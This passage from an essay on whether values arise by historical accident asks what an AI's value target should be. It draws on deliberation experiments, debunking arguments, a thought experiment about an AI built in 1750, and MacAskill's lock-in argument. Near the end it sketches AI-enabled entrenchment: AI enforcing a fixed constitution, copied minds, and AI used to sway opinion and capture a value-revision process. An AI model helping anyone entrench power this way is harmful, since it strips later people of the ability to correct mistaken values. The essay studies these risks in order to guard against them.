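This time, though, order made no clear difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. The figures were 59% for those who saw Switch first and 62% for the rest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had changed several things since the first study, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a good comparison. They did find that the choice of cases influenced philosophers' views on another principle, about whether harming someone face to face is worse. So order clearly affects philosophers' judgements about cases, but we don't know how often it affects which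 principles they endorse. A philosopher who returned to the problem for years might also see the cases in so many orders that the first one stopped mattering.

But a whole profession can first meet its cases in only one order. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka discusses a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back towards the five, so they are saved only because the one person's body stops the trolley. Moral philosophers widely think that diverting the trolley is permissible. Otsuka suspects this may be because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the looping track alongside a case like Switch. When he showed students a case like Push and then his own looping case, most of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one person was wrong.

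A show of hands in one lecture is weak evidence. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had looked briefly at published papers on the trolley problem and seen no strong link between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they reached. But authors choose the order, often after making up their minds, so their check doesn't test Otsuka's idea very well.

### Do deliberating groups reach the same conclusion?

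Groups might reflect better than individuals because their members can correct each other. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 2000 with over 500 mock juries, made up of more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Many juries considered the same case, in effect rerunning the same deliberation. Jurors gave their own judgements beforehand, so the researchers could see what the discussion changed.

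Deliberation made the juries' awards of damages larger and less predictable. A jury typically awarded more than its median member had favoured beforehand. When juries instead rated on a scale how severely to punish a defendant, deliberation raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones.

The same researchers had earlier found that people largely agree about which defendants deserve more punishment but vary enormously in how many dollars they would award. The dollar amount is like one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's free parameters because shared moral feelings don't determine it. A juror who proposes a persuasive figure can therefore have a large effect on the award.

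Groups that start with different views can move further apart. In an experiment by Hastie, Schkade and Sunstein, small groups from either Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, or Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberal groups were more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative on all three subjects. Members of each group also agreed more with each other, so someone who saw only one group could easily have mistaken its growing agreement for progress towards the truth.

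Mixing the groups might have changed this. In the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, random samples of citizens read balanced briefings and talk with trained moderators. These groups have not consistently become more extreme. The outcome therefore seems to depend heavily on how people deliberate, which supports Carlsmith's concern about who chooses the procedure.

None of these groups reflected for more than a few days. Forethought expects that advanced AI could eventually run billions of simulated reflections for each person, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, with different starting points and methods. If nearly all the simulations gave the same answer to a moral question, we could be fairly confident that the order of arguments and the method didn't matter for that question. But as in Music Lab, the participants would bring values that history had already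 shaped.

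## What should an AI aim at if values are partly accidental?

People might still hold values that depend on historical accidents even after long reflection. Before an AI's designers try to remove the influence of those accidents, they need to know whether an accidental origin counts against a value. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in connection with upbringing and evolution.

### Oxford or Harvard?

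In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. As Vavova recounts in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), he later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject the distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him, since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. Convictions that people get from their parents, as in Cohen's own Marxist upbringing, raise the same worry.

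The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that if you have good reasons for a belief, you needn't worry that it came from your upbringing and can count yourself lucky that it did. Vavova uses a thought experiment to show that this reply assumes the belief is correct, which is what's in doubt. You watch a video, read some data, and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then email to say that they hid subliminal cues in half of the participants' videos to make those participants misread the data, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't argue that since pet therapy obviously works, you must have been lucky and seen the harmless video.

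Vavova concludes that you should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the belief and your arguments for it, to think you are mistaken. Cohen had such a reason. He thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, so if there is a fact about the distinction, one of the two schools was misleading its students, and it could easily have been his. If he had known that Harvard's professors were charismatic and Oxford's were dull, he could have kept his belief, because Harvard's students would have been more likely to be swayed by their professors' charisma.

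We can look for a similar reason in the case of slavery. In a rerun of history where people still approve of it, many of them would presumably profit from it, and people often judge badly when their income is at stake. British abolitionists, by contrast, were asking their own country to bear a large cost. We can accept both points without assuming that slavery is wrong. They are the right kind of evidence to support a value that began by accident, though they are far from conclusive, because some opponents of slavery had interests of their own.

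A stricter rule would require us to give up any belief unless we could show independently that we were reliable. The philosopher Roger White objects that this leads to scepticism about nearly everything, because nobody can show that they aren't a brain in a vat without relying on some of the beliefs in question. Vavova agrees and distinguishes possible error from probable error. Imagining a rerun of history in which everyone approves of slavery shows only that we could be wrong. Evidence that many reruns would have ended that way is more like the experimenters' email.

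White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, also points out that what caused a belief can be a good reason for it. For example, he believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. In the same way, Anthony Benezet asked a good question when he asked why slaves had no natural rights, even if people listened only because of the American Revolution.

White thinks that when an accidental influence is worrying, the real problem is that other intelligent people disagree with us. This problem seems to extend to people in reruns of history, even though they don't exist. White considers a version of Cohen's case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry. Vavova replies that disagreement isn't essential, since a dictator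 could brainwash everybody into agreeing. Either way, how much we should worry depends on how good our evidence is about the other reruns, and for most values it is poor.

Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", where learning that an accident influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. The paper argues that we still have a reason to do something about the worry. Many of our values are probably gray cases. If so, designers shouldn't delete a value from an AI just because it might be accidental, but they should avoid making that value hard to reconsider.

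### Would a value be safe if it always recurred?

Cohen worries about influences that differ between people. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street raises a problem about evolution, which has shaped everyone's moral attitudes. For example, parents who felt a strong duty to their children left more descendants. Street asks moral realists how moral truths are related to what evolution favoured.

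Street argues that moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on our attitudes, can't explain how we come to know those truths. If evolution's influence on our attitudes is unrelated to the truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our attitudes matched them. If the two are related, evolution must have favoured people who could detect moral truths. Street thinks a better biological explanation is that certain attitudes made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the attitudes were true.

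Natural selection would probably have favoured care for children in every rerun of human history. Street's argument therefore casts doubt on values that always recur as much as on values that vary, and showing that a value isn't a historical accident doesn't answer the argument.

*Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* (Leffler, 2023) extends the dilemma to social and psychological causes, such as prejudice and loyalty to one's group. People's views on slavery and women's rights changed too fast for evolution to be the main explanation. An evolved tendency to cooperate may have played some part, but it explains very little about our particular views today. Social learning seems a better explanation, but it spreads false beliefs as easily as true ones. So if these influences have no connection with moral truth, they have probably led us away from it, and if they do, realists need to explain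 the connection.

Leffler's argument applies only to realists who think that moral facts have no effects in the world and that we know them by rational intuition. Leffler also calls an influence "contingent" if it isn't reliably connected to moral facts, even if it was bound to occur. In that sense, a value could be contingent and still appear in every rerun of history.

### Huemer's long trend

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defends this kind of realism by appealing to history. He accepts that perhaps only a small minority of our moral beliefs count as knowledge, and that culture in general is an unreliable guide to moral truth because cultures disagree so much. But he thinks arguments like Street's can't explain why values have become more liberal over many centuries, meaning that people increasingly respect each other as equals and oppose needless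 violence.

The change has been very large. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about three. Medieval governments executed people for stealing cabbages and tortured suspected witches until they named others. In 1804, the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over insulting remarks. According to Huemer, the best explanation for the trend is that people have gradually discovered that liberal values are correct.

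Leffler sets out how Huemer thinks societies became more liberal. It is hard to believe something radically different from what everyone around you believes, but fairly easy to go a little further than they do. Some people are more sensitive to moral truth than others and less easily biased. They become reformers, gain influence, and move their society slightly closer to the truth, and the next reformers start from there. If Huemer is right, societies should eventually become liberal in every rerun of history, though in some reruns it would take much longer.

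He argues that the trend is too consistent to be a random walk. He lists nine subjects on which attitudes have become more liberal: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine moving in the liberal direction would be 1 in 512. But the nine changes weren't independent. The campaign for women's rights grew out of the campaign against slavery, for instance, and powerful countries spread several of these values together. If the nine amount to only three independent changes, the chance rises to 1 in 8.

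Even if Huemer's trend toward liberal values isn't due to chance, moral truth might not be the cause. Leffler suggests that trade may have made countries more peaceful by leading people to think better of foreigners. This explanation doesn't require a special faculty of moral intuition or moral facts that have no effects. Hopster also argues, in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, that antirealism fits the historical evidence better. Liberal values might also have spread because of who won certain wars, as Forethought's essay on convergence pointed out. We can observe only one history, so Huemer's trend is weak evidence that liberal values would win in others.

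### Values with no truth to answer to

Vavova's case against Cohen depends on there being a fact about the distinction that he could get wrong. If antirealism is true, there may be no such fact about values, and an accidental origin can't show that a value is false. Similarly, a friendship isn't a mistake just because you might never have met your closest friend if you had taken a different job.

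Some philosophers hold views between realism as Huemer understands it and the claim that no moral view is better than another. They might say that moral truths depend on human attitudes, or on what any rational person would have to accept. Leffler thinks such views escape the extended dilemma because they make it less mysterious how we could know moral truths.

An accidental origin can still matter to an antirealist, though for different reasons. The accident may have left people with a false belief about the world, as when someone supports flogging only because they wrongly think it deters theft. Depending on an accident may also conflict with something else they value. Some people wouldn't mind if their view of marriage depended on who won a 17th-century battle, but many would, and they might trust that view less if they learned that it did.

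So realists have a reason to check accidental values for error, and antirealists have a reason to ask people whether they mind that their values arose by accident. Neither group has a reason to discard every value that could have been different.

### What would an AI built in 1750 have done?

We can compare possible targets for value learning by imagining that engineers in London had built an AI in 1750, several decades before Britain had an organised antislavery movement. If the target were the combined values of people alive at the time, what the AI learned would have depended on whom the engineers asked. If they had asked educated Londoners, it would probably have accepted slavery. If they had asked everyone in Barbados, where slaves far outnumbered free people, it could have rejected slavery. But in Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small minority, even a survey of everyone might have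 led the AI to accept it. Today, a survey nearly anywhere would lead the AI to condemn slavery. This target is easy to measure and doesn't require engineers to claim they know better than the public, but it gives an AI no way to notice when the public is wrong.

Aiming only at the values that recur in most reruns of history could filter out accidents, but it could also preserve bad values and discard good ones. Many ancient and medieval societies practised slavery without much contact with each other, which suggests that it would recur often. The movement to abolish it everywhere began only once, as far as we know. An AI built in 1750 to keep whatever recurs might therefore have kept slavery and discarded the movement against it as a local exception.

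The broad values that societies share don't settle which should take priority. A defender of this target could argue that the wish to be free recurs too, and abolition may follow from it, but respect for property and deference to superiors also recur, and slaveholders appealed to both. The result would also depend on how long each rerun lasted. If industry nearly always ends slavery by 2000, the reruns would favour abolition if they continued until then, but not if they stopped in 1750. Nobody can run them, either. Recurrence seems useful as a check, since a value that appears in only one society deserves a closer look, but it would be a bad rule for deciding which values to keep.

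An AI built in 1750 would have had a better chance of opposing slavery if it had aimed at people's idealised values rather than the values they held. Christopher Leslie Brown's history suggests that many people already had doubts about slavery but didn't act on them, so the AI might not have had to extrapolate very far to find opposition. But some slaveholders might have learned every relevant fact and still wanted slaves. The result would also have depended on how the engineers defined reflection, and given what they knew in 1750, they might have defined it as closer study of scripture.

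Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in that role negotiate those norms. A general assistant, for example, would follow a shared ideal of what a good assistant does rather than give users whatever they want. They object to using preferences as the target because a ranking of people's preferences doesn't show whether those preferences are acceptable, and because one set of aggregated preferences suits neither the variety of human interests nor the many uses of AI.

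If planters, merchants and customers had negotiated the norms for an AI that kept a sugar plantation's accounts in 1750, they might have agreed quickly. If the slaves had also taken part and been free to refuse, they would hardly have agreed to norms that helped to keep them enslaved. This is an advantage over averaging, because a minority that can refuse doesn't lose just by being small. But negotiation works only if the right people take part, and in 1750 the law didn't recognise slaves as people who could negotiate. They would also have needed protection from threats, since people who fear a whipping will agree to almost any norm.

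Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, worry that negotiators with bad values would give those values official approval. They propose a fixed floor, with competence as the AI's objective and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how it pursues that objective. An AI could help write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial. It could not lie to a patient, even to make them more likely to take their medicine. Above the floor, it could adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how much weight to give the family over the individual.

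Kazeev and Phan choose these goals because developers can check them against something other than public approval, such as whether a forecast came true or a medical recommendation improved health. The floor therefore depends less on historical accident than most targets do, since a good harvest forecast would still be good if history had gone differently. They accept that the commitment to such standards also comes from a particular tradition.

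The floor gives much less protection against slavery. An accurate and honest AI could not have repeated false claims that slaves were happy, but it could have run a plantation's accounts competently and within the law. It would also have had to refuse a runaway who asked for a forged pass. Kazeev and Phan define lawfulness as rules that apply predictably to everyone, including the state, and say this doesn't require an AI to obey every unjust statute or grant every lawful request. They also want AI not to help people gain arbitrary power, and a slave owner's power fits that description fairly well. But in 1750 the law granted that power, and courts enforced it predictably.

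The same gap exists today. Kazeev and Phan say their commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, domestic violence and corruption. Corruption clearly breaks the rule about lawfulness, but they also report that hitting children at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions. An honest AI would have to tell parents about the harm hitting does, but parents who knew this could still think discipline mattered more, and the floor gives the AI no basis for saying they are wrong. The floor is a good minimum, but it doesn't settle most moral questions.

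The target can also be a process for revising values instead of a fixed list of them. Developers could collect judgements again every few years, publish their reasons for each change, and let people affected by the AI challenge it. In 1750, an AI under such a process would have begun by helping slave owners, but it could have changed as abolitionists persuaded people, provided that it hadn't been used to silence them first. But somebody would still have had to start the movement, and if abolition depended on a rare political moment, slaves might have waited centuries for the process to help them.

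None of these targets would reliably have produced an AI that opposed slavery in 1750. Those with the best chance gave slaves a say or went well beyond people's existing opinions, but the engineers would have needed unusual moral views to choose either. A process open to revision would have made their mistakes easier to correct, and it can be combined with any of the other targets. My own view shouldn't settle the choice, but the example favours a modest floor, a say for everyone affected, and regular revision over any target meant to settle the answer once.

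### Asking people separately

Some accidents are easier to avoid because they happen while developers are collecting judgements. The simplest precaution is to have raters answer before they see anyone else's answers. That was enough to prevent the accidental party splits in Macy and colleagues' political experiment. Discussion may still improve people's judgements, so developers could record answers before and after it, as researchers did with mock juries.

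When raters talk to each other, developers can divide them into separate panels and report how much the panels differ. Suppose ten panels of 100 people discuss whether an AI should ever lie to spare someone's feelings, and the average share saying yes is 50%. If everyone had answered independently, each panel's share would typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points. If the shares actually differ by about 15 points, the variance is nine times what independent answers would produce. One panel of 100 then estimates the average outcome only as precisely as about 11 people who answered alone. With a single panel of 1,000, developers would get one figure that looks precise and couldn't tell how easily it could have been different.

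Developers could treat the later steps the same way, by training the model with several random seeds, combining the ratings by more than one rule, and checking whether removing one weak answer changes which of the others wins. An AI could give a firm verdict where all these versions agree, and otherwise describe the main views or ask the user for more information. This would cost more than training one model once, but much of it requires no extra raters.

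The evidence for these measures comes mainly from experiments on songs, opinions and jury awards. It shows that independent answers avoid one source of accident, but it doesn't show that a model trained on them gives better moral advice. Separate panels also can't remove the effects of accidents that happened before the raters were born, though recruiting panels in different countries might help a little.

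ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, models how values change over time, using texts from the 13th to the 21st century and language models that represent different centuries. It tests whether AI systems can keep up with changing values, predict how values will change next, and account for how their own advice can change people's values. An AI that could keep up well would be less likely to hold people to the values of the year it was trained.

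Predicting the next change is riskier as a guide to what an AI should value. In the surveys described earlier, Australians came to care less about obedience in children and Pakistanis came to care more. If both trends continued for the same length of time again, hardly any Australians would value obedience and about two thirds of Pakistanis would. An AI that treated the predicted values as better ones would push the two countries in opposite directions. In 1750, the Atlantic slave trade was still growing, so an AI that followed the trend then could have favored more slavery. ProgressGym's texts also record only one history, so a model trained on them may learn a path that other reruns of history would not have followed.

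### Choices that might last

Mistakes in an AI's values would matter less if people could always correct them later. But in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could make some of them last for an extremely long time. He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, where a feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if how it would turn out in the long run was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

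They apply this to values. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors could have ended up with many different values before some date, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. This definition is broader than the one in the models of songs and technologies, because it doesn't require any option to gain an early lead and keep it. For example, a war would lock in a path if its winner determined how the world's values developed for the next million years, even if those values kept changing.

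Values have rarely lasted in the past, because the people who held them died, their children thought differently, or rivals overthrew them. MacAskill describes how AI could weaken each of these causes. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in many places. If later versions started to interpret the constitution differently, officials could reload the original and ask it how to interpret the text. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the US Constitution.

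Other technologies could have similar effects. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the government and the army with copies of himself that never had to die. People might also choose the values of the AI systems and children who come after them, or edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious beliefs. A single world government would face no foreign rivals. Even without one, if attacking other star systems proves much harder than defending them, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely.

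MacAskill says the American founders' liberal values might persist in this way if the United States built the first superintelligent AI and used it to protect those values. But the constitution they wrote required states to return escaped slaves, and Madison owned slaves. An AI in 1850 that checked every dispute against the founders' views would have served the abolitionists poorly.

### Do early effects wash out?

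The usual objection is that effects like these fade over time. Earlier generations' attempts to make things permanent have constantly failed, so we shouldn't expect today's choices to make a predictable difference in a million years. People who accept this often make an exception for human extinction, because its effects would last.

MacAskill doubts that extinction is so special. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another intelligent species would more likely than not evolve eventually. If none did, he thinks there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Extinction would then mainly affect which civilisation lives here. Preventing it is worthwhile only if we can judge, at least to some extent, which civilisations are better, and someone who can do that has less reason to think comparing different human futures is hopeless.

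MacAskill also replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. A regime might be able to entrench itself for only ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the regime would have lasted over 10,000 years after ten of them.

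Whether such a regime survives depends on how its risk of failure changes over time. If it has a 5% chance of losing power each period, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten periods and is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 5% but halves every period, the regime has about a 90% chance of lasting for ever. The wash-out objection assumes that some risk of change always remains, as it does when children learn imperfectly from their parents. MacAskill's argument requires the risk to keep shrinking quickly.

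We have no example of a government whose risk of losing power kept falling like this. Perfect copying and constant surveillance could reduce several risks at once, but as Robin Hanson points out, software and long-lived institutions also change. MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in how good the future could be will disappear this century. That figure is a personal judgement, and I wouldn't rely on it. But a lasting mistake would be so bad that even a much smaller chance of one is a reason to be careful about which values we give powerful AI systems.

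### The cost of staying open

Leaving an AI's target open to change seems an obvious precaution in case we are wrong, but the target could also change for the worse. Forethought's essay points out that failing to secure your values might seem reckless if it means risking a fascist regime taking over your society one day. People who now have legal equality could lose it under a process that leaves everything open to revision. Someone could also take control of the process, or use AI to change public opinion and then ask the public what it wants.

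A fascist could use the same argument to protect fascism from liberal democracy, and a planter in 1750 could have used it to protect slavery. That doesn't make all values equally good, but whoever has power will find the argument persuasive, whatever their values. If everyone acts on it, the values that last will be those of the group that gained control first, and which group that is could easily be an accident.

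Whether to make a value permanent or leave it open to revision depends on how likely later people are to do better than we would. Suppose we are 80% confident in some value. Making it permanent carries a 20% chance of a permanent mistake. If we leave it open, the risk depends on how well people revise their views, and they might end up with less than an 80% chance of being right. Strong protection seems reasonable for a view as widely shared and well examined as the condemnation of slavery. But hardly anyone has thought for long about how to treat AI systems, so it would be reckless to prevent people from changing their minds about that.

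Protection can also be temporary. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and prohibited amending that clause before then. This was a shameful thing to protect, but Congress banned the trade as soon as the protection expired. Developers could likewise set dates on which an AI's protected values lapse unless people renew them. But an end date works only if those who benefit from the protection haven't used the time to make themselves impossible to remove, as MacAskill's regime could with its ten-year head start.
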